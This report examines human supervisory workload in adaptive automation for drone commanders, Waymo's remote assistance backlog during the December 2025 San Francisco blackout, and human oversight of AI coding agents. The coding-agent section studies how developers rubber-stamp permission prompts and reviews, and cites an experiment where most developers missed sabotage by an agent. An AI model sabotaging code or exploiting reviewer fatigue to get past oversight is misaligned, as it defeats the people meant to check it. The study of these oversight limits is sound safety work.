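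Ten people worked without this help and eight with it. On a performance scale from 0 to 1, the average under overload was 0.56 without help, 0.77 with automated tasks and 0.72 with changes in communication. With both kinds of help it was 0.66, lower than with either kind alone. The researchers warn that these averages cover different sets of tasks, which makes some of the comparisons unreliable. When participants changed a radio setting by voice, the system treated the spoken frequency as correct whatever they said, which made that task easier. The study also had no group that received automation at random or fixed times, so the help itself may have improved performance whether or not the sensors triggered it at the right moment.

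A system that reacts to every estimate may keep taking tasks away and giving them back, so the operator has to keep checking who is doing what. Waiting for three estimates reduces this risk but delays the help. Each estimate also uses 30 seconds of data, so a sudden overload could last half a minute or more before the system responded. Many of the peaks in OFFSET lasted only a few minutes, so the operator might have to take the task back soon after handing it over.

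The handover may also come just as the operator is working out what has gone wrong. In the U.S. Army study of 24 aviators mentioned earlier, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*) compared automation that took over by itself with automation that took over only if the pilot agreed. Pilots understood the situation better and trusted the automation more appropriately when they could choose. The choice had no significant overall effect on workload, but displays that explained what the automation was doing, and why, increased it.

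The researchers recommend asking operators first and forcing takeovers only in emergencies. This seems sensible, but the operators who most need help may be too busy to notice the offer. Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces*, suggest a graded response. Their system weighs the benefit of each change against the disruption to the operator, and reserves the more disruptive changes for very high workload.

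### New people, new tasks and real stress

Vogl and colleagues triggered their automation with a task model instead of body sensors. In their November 2025 report, they call turning noisy body signals into live decisions "currently technically infeasible". SAHRTA did this in the laboratory, where the interface recorded the person's current task and passed it to the algorithm, but a commander's next task in the field is much harder to know.

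Results for new people are fairly encouraging. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, Giolando and Adams (2025) had 64 people do a version of the NASA task battery and predicted their workload one, two and four minutes ahead. They tested the models on people whose data they had left out of training. With enough past data, the correlations for overall workload exceeded 0.5 at all three intervals, and the predictions were better than assuming workload would stay the same. Predicting four minutes ahead required four minutes of past data.

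A warning several minutes ahead would let a system offer help before the operator was overloaded. But a correlation of 0.5 could still mean many false alarms and missed peaks. The experiment also changed the workload every seven and a half minutes, so the models may have partly learned this regular pattern. As in the earlier studies, the workload values treated as correct came from IMPRINT Pro.

Bhagat Smith and Adams (2024) conclude in their survey of the field, *Workload Estimation for Unknown Tasks*, that models can carry over to new people doing similar tasks, but that no widely accepted method works for unfamiliar tasks. A raised heart rate may reflect mental effort at a desk and physical effort on a staircase, so a model trained on one task can misestimate workload on the other. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) reports an algorithm that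 works across people, tasks and kinds of teamwork, but the algorithm estimates only the speech component of workload.

OFFSET tested all three kinds of change at once by applying networks trained on one simulated aircraft to different people, a swarm and a stressful field exercise. The workload estimates rose during several periods when the commanders clearly had more to do, which is some evidence that the networks still worked under the new conditions. But nobody had an independent measure of the true workload, so the exercise could not show how accurate the estimates were. The commanders were also not in danger themselves, as a pilot or soldier might be.

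For live use, missing data may be as serious a problem as inaccurate models. Filling gaps with average values is defensible when researchers analyse a shift afterwards, but in a live system it could make an overloaded operator with a broken sensor look normal. The system would need to show that the reading was missing and keep the division of work unchanged until the operator or a colleague decided to change it.

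## Robotaxis in a city blackout: when every vehicle asks for help at once

Most of the swarm's robots could wait or fly home if their commander was slow to give the next order. A self-driving taxi, or robotaxi, is harder to leave waiting because it may be stopped in a traffic lane. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dark intersections and waited for remote staff to respond.

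Waymo's cars drive themselves. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent, who replies with information or advice. No agent watches a particular car. After answering one request, the agent returns to a shared pool and takes the next, which may come from a different car. Few real jobs are closer to the queueing model, in which interchangeable operators serve one line of requests.

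The harm from a late answer depends on what the vehicle does in the meantime. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. But on the day of the blackout, some cars that had asked for confirmation at a dark traffic light stood still until they got a reply.

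### From noon to 11 p.m.

The most detailed account of the day comes from a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. In it, Waymo (2026) gave these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights fail, and for some hours the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
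| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park cars or return them to the depot |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car stands still for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. The stops totalled at least 53 hours. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it.

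Waymo warned against treating the count as a measure of its cars' effect on traffic. Some stops came from congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or an ordinary wait behind a stationary vehicle, not from dark signals. The company also argued that only an expert review of each stop can show for certain whether the car needed help. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

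These caveats are reasonable, and they all suggest that the count overstates the problem. But the count also leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes and treats a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour one. When the regulator asked how long the stoppages lasted before Waymo took corrective action, the company gave the times of the surge and the suspension, but not the length of the stops.

The filing counts stops, and one car can stop several times. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, treated the figure as a count of cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) made the same mistake.

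At a hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials said that emergency dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one call spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. First responders moved at least two cars themselves.

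Waymo's backlog had therefore created work for people outside the company. A dispatcher who spends 53 minutes on hold has less attention for other emergencies, and a firefighter cannot fight a fire while moving a robotaxi. Waymo's stop count excludes this work, which is the kind the escalation principle describes.

### Why averages hide a blackout

Many of the cars' requests that evening shared a cause, and staffing plans based on averages fail under such correlated demand. If 800 cars each had a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute, independently of one another, agents would get an average of eight requests a minute, and more than 16 in fewer than 1% of minutes. If each request took 30 seconds, ten agents would be busy 40% of the time, which would seem to leave ample spare capacity.

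If a blackout raises the chance to 10% for every car, the agents get 80 requests a minute, four times as many as they can handle. One hour of this in a 30-day month raises the monthly average from 8 requests a minute to 8.1, so a manager who looked at the average would see almost no change.

A ratio of staff to vehicles has the same weakness, because it leaves out how many cars will ask for help at once and how long each answer will take. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Even if all 829 cars in the blackout area had asked for help at the same instant, 70 agents taking ten seconds per request would have answered them all in about two minutes. At a minute per request, they would have needed about twelve minutes.

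Sharing agents between cities helps when a problem is local, because when few cars in Arizona need help, more agents are free to answer cars in San Francisco. It helps much less when a software fault or communications failure affects every city.

### Could seventy agents have kept up?

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It attributes the backlog to a "concentrated spike" in requests. Waymo has not published hourly figures, but a rough estimate is possible.

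If half of the 7,000 crossings fell within one hour and each led to one request, the agents received about 58 requests a minute. At that rate, 70 agents would have fallen behind only if each request took more than about 72 seconds (70 ÷ 58 ≈ 1.2 minutes). Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that a typical exchange lasts only seconds. If each request took ten seconds, about ten of the 70 agents would have been busy at any moment.

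On these figures, there should have been no backlog. The estimate assumes one request per crossing, which may even be too high, since Waymo describes such checks as occasional. So something else in the estimate must be badly wrong for that evening. The table shows the longest handling time at which agents could have kept up with 3,500 crossings an hour.

| Agents free to answer | One request per crossing | Two requests | Four requests |
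|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 72 seconds | 36 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 35 | 36 seconds | 18 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |

The number of available agents may have been well below 70. That figure is a worldwide total from two months later, so some agents would have been handling requests from cars in other cities. Waymo also sends each request only to agents certified for that type of question, and has not published how many people on shift could answer questions about dark signals.

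Handling times may have been longer too. Some of the agents' routine tasks are simple, such as checking whether a car is clean or occupied. Judging whether it is safe to enter a dark intersection full of impatient drivers and other stalled robotaxis probably takes longer. The surge also began at about sunset, when unlit streets become hard to see, although Waymo's filing does not mention this.

The agents' workload could also rise if the cars stopped resolving requests on their own. Waymo told Markey that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that cars send 200 requests a minute and resolve 90% of them alone, which leaves 20 for the agents. If the cars instead wait for a human answer every time, the agents have to handle all 200, a tenfold increase, even though the cars send no more requests than before.

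Stalled cars can also create further requests. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they may give permission to a car that is stuck behind another one still waiting. The stuck car can't use that permission, and may have to send another request once the road is clear. It would be better to answer the car at the front first, but the software would need to track which cars are blocking which.

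Smith also considered that the cars might have lost wireless communications or rejected the agents' advice. Waymo's later explanation makes a total loss of communications unlikely. Rejected advice and poor queue management are both consistent with a surge in requests.

Four figures would go a long way towards settling the question:

- how many requests each car made, minute by minute
- how long agents took to handle them that evening
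- how many agents were on shift and certified to answer
- how much demand came from other cities

With these, an analyst could build the kind of simulation that researchers use for drone operators and test whether more agents, faster answers or fewer questions would have prevented the backlog.

### What the companies will not disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven declined to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called its request rates and staffing ratios confidential business information. It also argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its cars drive.

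The number of requests is essential for judging whether there are enough agents, though Waymo is right that it is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, since a cautious car may ask many questions it could have answered alone. The commercial argument for withholding the number is also weaker for one past evening than for current operations, and a company could give such data to a regulator in confidence. Waymo at first claimed that its stoppage data was also confidential, then decided to publish the count.

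At the March hearing, the city's supervisors asked what Waymo's ratio of remote staff to cars was and when the company would increase its capacity. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to give these details. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, said that Waymo analyses demand in detail and can add agents to match. Any agents Waymo added that evening were not enough to prevent the backlog.

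Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to Waymo's reliance on agents in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. This is plausible for transmission delays. Waymo gives the median one-way delay as 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 for those in the United States, and the extra tenth of a second is negligible when a car waits two minutes. The number of agents may have mattered, however. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster, which is consistent with staffing for average demand.

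### Alerts, blackout areas and incident teams

Waymo now has an automatic alert for surges in requests about traffic lights that are not working. On 20 December, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after these requests surged. An alert could shorten that interval, but its value depends on how managers respond, because the alert itself does not add agents or take cars off the road.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, argued in a Fortune article that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure". Suspending service is a form of load shedding, like holding aircraft on the ground, but in both cases the vehicles already under way still need somewhere to go. Cars that drive back to a depot may cross more dark intersections and send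 more requests for help. Parking nearby avoids this, and Waymo told its cars to pull over so that it could bring them back in waves.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, links demand to staffing more directly. It told Markey in a letter that it monitors the utilisation of its remote staff in real time and, when necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or moves work to another centre. Zoox gave no threshold, so it is unclear how early it would act. But a rule based on utilisation can reduce demand while agents still have some time to spare, whereas a surge alert may come when the queue is already growing.

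Waymo also had earlier signs of trouble. Traffic lights had been failing since noon, and its own facilities had lost power by about 3 p.m. Suspending the whole service at noon would have been hard to justify, because the cars were coping. Calling in extra agents or sending fewer cars into the area would have cost much less and might have helped by 5 p.m.

The most promising change is a system for marking blackout areas. Cars that receive this information need less confirmation before treating an intersection with dark signals as a four-way stop. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Marking an area once can replace separate requests from hundreds of cars. If it removed 80% of the requests in the earlier estimate, 58 a minute would fall to about 12, and even ten agents could spend 51 seconds on each. Waymo's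 filing gives no figure for the actual reduction.

The filing also describes a round-the-clock team of incident managers and a network of over 100 specialists whom Waymo can call on. Such a team could keep the city informed and decide sooner to suspend service. It does not shorten the agents' queue unless its members also answer requests, and briefing them may take time, as briefing newcomers did in the software outage.

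The team may help most with calls from the emergency services. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the hearing that the company had made sure a line would always be open during large events. A 2024 California law, AB 1777, requires companies to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds from 1 July 2026. To meet that standard in a blackout, a company probably needs staff who only answer these calls, because staff who also deal with stranded cars will be busiest when the fire department calls.

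Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, said that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car even when firefighters get through to them. The city's fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo to connect its software to their notices of areas to avoid, which would keep some cars out of those areas. Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing.

### When the human gives the wrong answer

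Cars that request help less often make more decisions on their own. Whether this is more dangerous depends on how often the cars and the human agents make mistakes.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up passengers. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles, several of them driven by people, also passed the stopped bus.

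The companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office's report cites this case as a reason for doubt. The safeguard probably works better when an agent suggests a path than when an agent identifies an object for the car. The car can detect a cyclist in the suggested path and wait, but it has little basis for rejecting an answer about something it could not identify itself.

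A backlog could make such mistakes more likely, because agents who see a long queue may hurry, and Waymo judges them on handling time as well as correctness. Removing the easy questions would give agents more time for the hard ones, which could improve their answers.

However, cars that share software can share mistakes. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced that it had barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered the same closed construction zone. A wrongly marked blackout area could affect every car in it, whereas an agent's wrong answer usually affects only one. Cars should still ask for help when they detect something that does not fit a simple blackout, such as power returning on one street before the next, or a police officer directing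 traffic at an intersection where the software expects a four-way stop.

A software fix is also hard to assess until the same conditions return. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes of school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The remedy was a software update, and on 9 November 2026 the federal road safety regulator began reviewing whether it had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. Evidence about the blackout fix will accumulate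 much more slowly, because school buses are on the road every school day and a blackout on the scale of December's is rare.

### Later stoppages and new rules

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" that affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). A Chinese technology column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety routine that stopped the cars in place. If so, extra remote staff could not have helped, because their answers could not have reached the cars.

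Beijing suspended new robotaxi approvals a few weeks later. Authorisations were back in force by July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). A draft national standard completed in June would require cars to handle a situation sensibly by themselves when communications are unstable or remote help fails. This addresses the weakness seen in both Wuhan and San Francisco, where cars stood in traffic because they could not get an answer. Smith had argued for a similar measure in the United States, a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stop.

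Texas has also tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders, and will require licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). A plan would be more useful if it stated how many simultaneous requests the company can handle and what its cars will do when requests exceed that number.

San Francisco had two more mass stoppages in 2026. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*), and some reportedly ran out of charge and blocked the road (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Better information about dark signals would not have prevented this, and agents answering questions could not recharge the cars or make up for the shortage of tow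 trucks and clear roads.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several Waymo cars caused traffic jams on 18 November because they could not get through flooded streets. This time the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Reducing the fleet early probably left fewer cars to get stuck, although there is no comparison with a full fleet in the same storm. The company could not have prepared for the substation fire this way, because nobody forecast it.

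Koopman worried about an earthquake, which would also come without warning. Within a minute, it could put out the traffic lights, cut the connection to remote staff and close the roads to the depots. Waymo's surge alert would be of little use if the cars' requests could not get through, so each car would need to find a safe place to stop without remote help.

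## AI coding agents: human review when machines produce work faster than people can check it

Waymo's remote staff respond to help requests from cars that mostly drive themselves. Programmers who use AI coding agents do similar work, but they also have to check what the agents produce. A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes code, runs commands and tests the result with little human help. It can often finish a change faster than a person can read it, and one developer can run several agents at once.

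A coding agent creates two kinds of work for its supervisor. It may stop to ask for approval before it runs a command that could do damage. When it has finished, someone reviews the code, usually as a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues can discuss, approve or reject. Approving a command takes seconds, but the agent can't continue until someone does it, while a review takes much longer and can usually wait.

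Reviewing an agent's code and checking its actions before approving them each cover problems that the other can miss. For example, a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that care with one check does not guarantee care with the other. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

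### One developer, several agents

Suppose each agent asks for approval 12 times an hour and finishes one change an hour. If each approval takes the developer 20 seconds and each review takes 12 minutes, each agent takes up 16 minutes of every hour. These figures are invented, but running three agents at once is realistic. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users for *ParallelPilot*, and eight usually ran three sessions at once.

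| Arrangement | Approvals (minutes per hour) | Reviews (minutes per hour) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 12 | 36 | 80% |
| Four agents | 16 | 48 | 107% |
| Four agents, 5 seconds per approval | 4 | 48 | 87% |
| Four agents, no approvals | 0 | 48 | 80% |
| Five agents, no approvals | 0 | 60 | 100% |

Most of the time goes on reviews, so removing every approval makes room for only one more agent.

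The totals don't account for interruptions. With three agents, 36 approval requests arrive each hour, or about seven during each 12-minute review. If the developer finishes the review first, a request that arrives during it waits six minutes on average for a 20-second answer. If the developer answers immediately, the review is split into pieces less than two minutes long. Either way, the requests add work when the developer is already busy, as clumsy automation does in a cockpit. An expired password could also stop all three agents at once, a small example of correlated demand.

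As with the drones, a waiting agent makes no new requests, which limits the queue for approvals. Finished changes have no such limit if agents start new tasks while the old ones wait for review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the condition for keeping up as

number of outputs × review time per output ≤ reviewer time available

This is the utilisation formula with a limit of 100%. Unlike an operator in a refinery or a robotaxi centre, a developer can meet the condition at any time by reading less carefully. In the table, cutting each approval from 20 seconds to five makes the work of overseeing four agents fit within the hour again.

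*Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Hurried reviewers keep the queue short, so a manager who tracks only its length would not notice that the reviews had got worse.

### How often users approve, and how often they interrupt

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published the most detailed figures on approvals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some time used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

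Experience changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

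Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. However, the data cover people who had signed up within about five months, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged at least five a day and may have differed from other users from the start. A rate per turn also doesn't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

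### What a high approval rate can mean

If 99% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99% of them. An approval rate of 97% therefore doesn't show whether users are supervising very well or not at all. They could be approving requests because they are tired, or because the agent has proved reliable enough that they check less. Researchers need other measurements to distinguish these explanations.

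| Explanation | Test with planted dangerous requests | Later audit of approved requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests, attentive user | User catches most of them | Almost nothing harmful |
| Justified trust | User misses many, whether rested or tired | Almost nothing harmful |
| Fatigue | User misses more as the session goes on | Harmful actions if the agent proposes any, more of them late in sessions |

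Anthropic ran the first test. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The drop suggests fatigue or habit, but testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on, before a long session could have tired them. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "approve", or cared little about a test environment that contained none of their own work. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late results also come from different people.

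Some approval prompts are hard to judge however alert the user is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in that study. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

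Users reject Claude Code's proposals when they have something meaningful to judge. They rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Disagreeing with a plan is easier than spotting a dangerous command, and many rejections were probably about preferences, not safety. Still, the difference makes it unlikely that users had stopped reading altogether.

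Trusting the agent can be a sensible use of time. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, a developer who read each request for 20 seconds would spend about 56 hours reading for every dangerous one. Few developers would spend that long to protect a scratch file, but it might be worthwhile to protect a hospital's patient records.

### Trust in reviewers of finished code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same pattern in code review. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments became fewer and shorter. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

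Yu and colleagues think habituation is a better explanation than justified trust for why reviewers became more approving, because those reviewers also commented less. This evidence is weak, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents were updated during the study, and the researchers did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. The typical time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because queues grew longer, although nobody measured how long people spent reading.

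Auditing a random sample of approved changes would help to establish whether the reviewers' trust was justified. It was justified if the share of changes with serious faults fell as approvals rose.

### Attention when failures are rare

Older research gives good reason to expect these misses. Wu and colleagues cite findings that people pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times and monitor automation less closely when busy with other tasks. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people doing several tasks at once detected fewer failures of an automated system when its reliability was constant than when it varied. This did not happen when monitoring was their only task. In later visual search experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare.

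A better agent can make its user worse at catching the mistakes that remain. Suppose an agent's dangerous requests fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and the user's catch rate falls from 50% to 10%. Out of 10,000 requests, the number of dangerous ones that get through drops from 50 to nine. The system is much safer overall, although the user now stops only one dangerous request instead of 50.

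Researchers call this reduced checking "complacency", a concept that Dekker and Hollnagel criticized as a folk model. Experimenters can avoid circular reasoning by planting commands and testing whether the catch rate changes with the number of earlier prompts.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether their checks worked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They ran generic checks and did not look for evidence of the particular fault. Long and colleagues cite another experiment, with over 100 developers, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by an agent. When a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

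### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests (changes added to the shared code) per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

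Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute an increase by a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI, but could not tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 because more people were also submitting changes. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

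| Measure | Before | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

These shares allow a rough estimate of how much careful reviewing people did. For every 100 pull requests before the change, 39 got a written comment. Volume then rose to 310, of which 21%, or about 65, got one. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so this equals about 43 for the original number of staff, hardly more than before. The typical reviewer likewise completed about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. People's capacity for detailed review seems to have stayed nearly fixed, and the extra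 pull requests were handled by software or approved with no sign of close reading.

Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, so it includes waiting and can't be used as handling time in a queueing model. Reviewers also left about 9% more comments on the AI-written pull requests, but those pull requests did not go through more rounds of revision.

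The proportion of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and the proportion among a developer's own pull requests did not rise after they began using AI. Reversions per developer rose by about 1.4 times, but the number of pull requests rose faster.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that the lost human review did not matter, because a team reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, usually a serious one. It may never reverse confusing code that slows down the next developer. He and colleagues warn that their measures do not cover defects, outages or maintainability. The result could also mean that the automated reviewers were good, or that quick human reviews had never prevented many reversions.

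The delays eventually eased, but mainly because fewer changes went through careful review. Among merged changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merging in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific people may account for it. The rate fell below 30% for contributors who ran fleets of agents. However, people had reviewed only about half of these contributors' changes in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents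 cannot fully explain the low rate.

Developers describe a heavier review burden. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which included interviews with 24 developers who do a lot of reviewing, reports that larger and more numerous pull requests lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews.

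### A survey of mental fatigue

Coding agents can save people time writing code while making the remaining work harder, so a simple question about workload may not reveal the strain. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both.

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, March 2026) presents a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies, who were not specifically programmers. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had felt mentally fatigued from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity. Fortune (2026) reports that workers whose AI tasks needed more oversight spent 14% more mental effort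 at work and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

The survey shows that a minority of AI users recognise this kind of fatigue, but it can't establish the cause. Its main question named AI as the source, so respondents had to judge what caused their tiredness as well as report it. People with the most demanding jobs may also oversee the most AI. *AI Brain Fry* (theworkforward) reports 39% more major errors, but that figure comes from workers' own reports rather than a count of mistakes. It would be much more informative to follow the same people before and after they began supervising agents, using error records as well as questionnaires.

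### Treating attention as a limited budget

If supervisors tire, sending them more requests may make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 possible actions by a coding agent. Software gave each action a risk score, allowed those below a threshold and passed the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the probability of judging a dangerous action correctly, depended on the number of requests already reviewed:

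reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests reviewed − capacity)

Reliability is 1 until the number of requests exceeds the reviewer's capacity. The formula then applies, and reliability falls to a minimum of 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a reliability of 1 for the first 25 requests, 0.6 after 45 and 0.2 after 65.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
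|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Past a certain point, a tired reviewer misses more dangerous actions than the number of additional ones that reach the reviewer. Turan acknowledges that this result comes from the assumed fatigue curve, not from data on people. About two-thirds of the actions in the test set were dangerous or needed approval, whereas most requests in ordinary use are harmless and could exhaust the reviewer long before a dangerous one arrives.

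In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands when fresh, which suggests that the model's assumption of 100% is far too high. With 17% in the model, human approval would add little at any level of load, so improving what the reviewer sees might matter more than reducing the number of requests.

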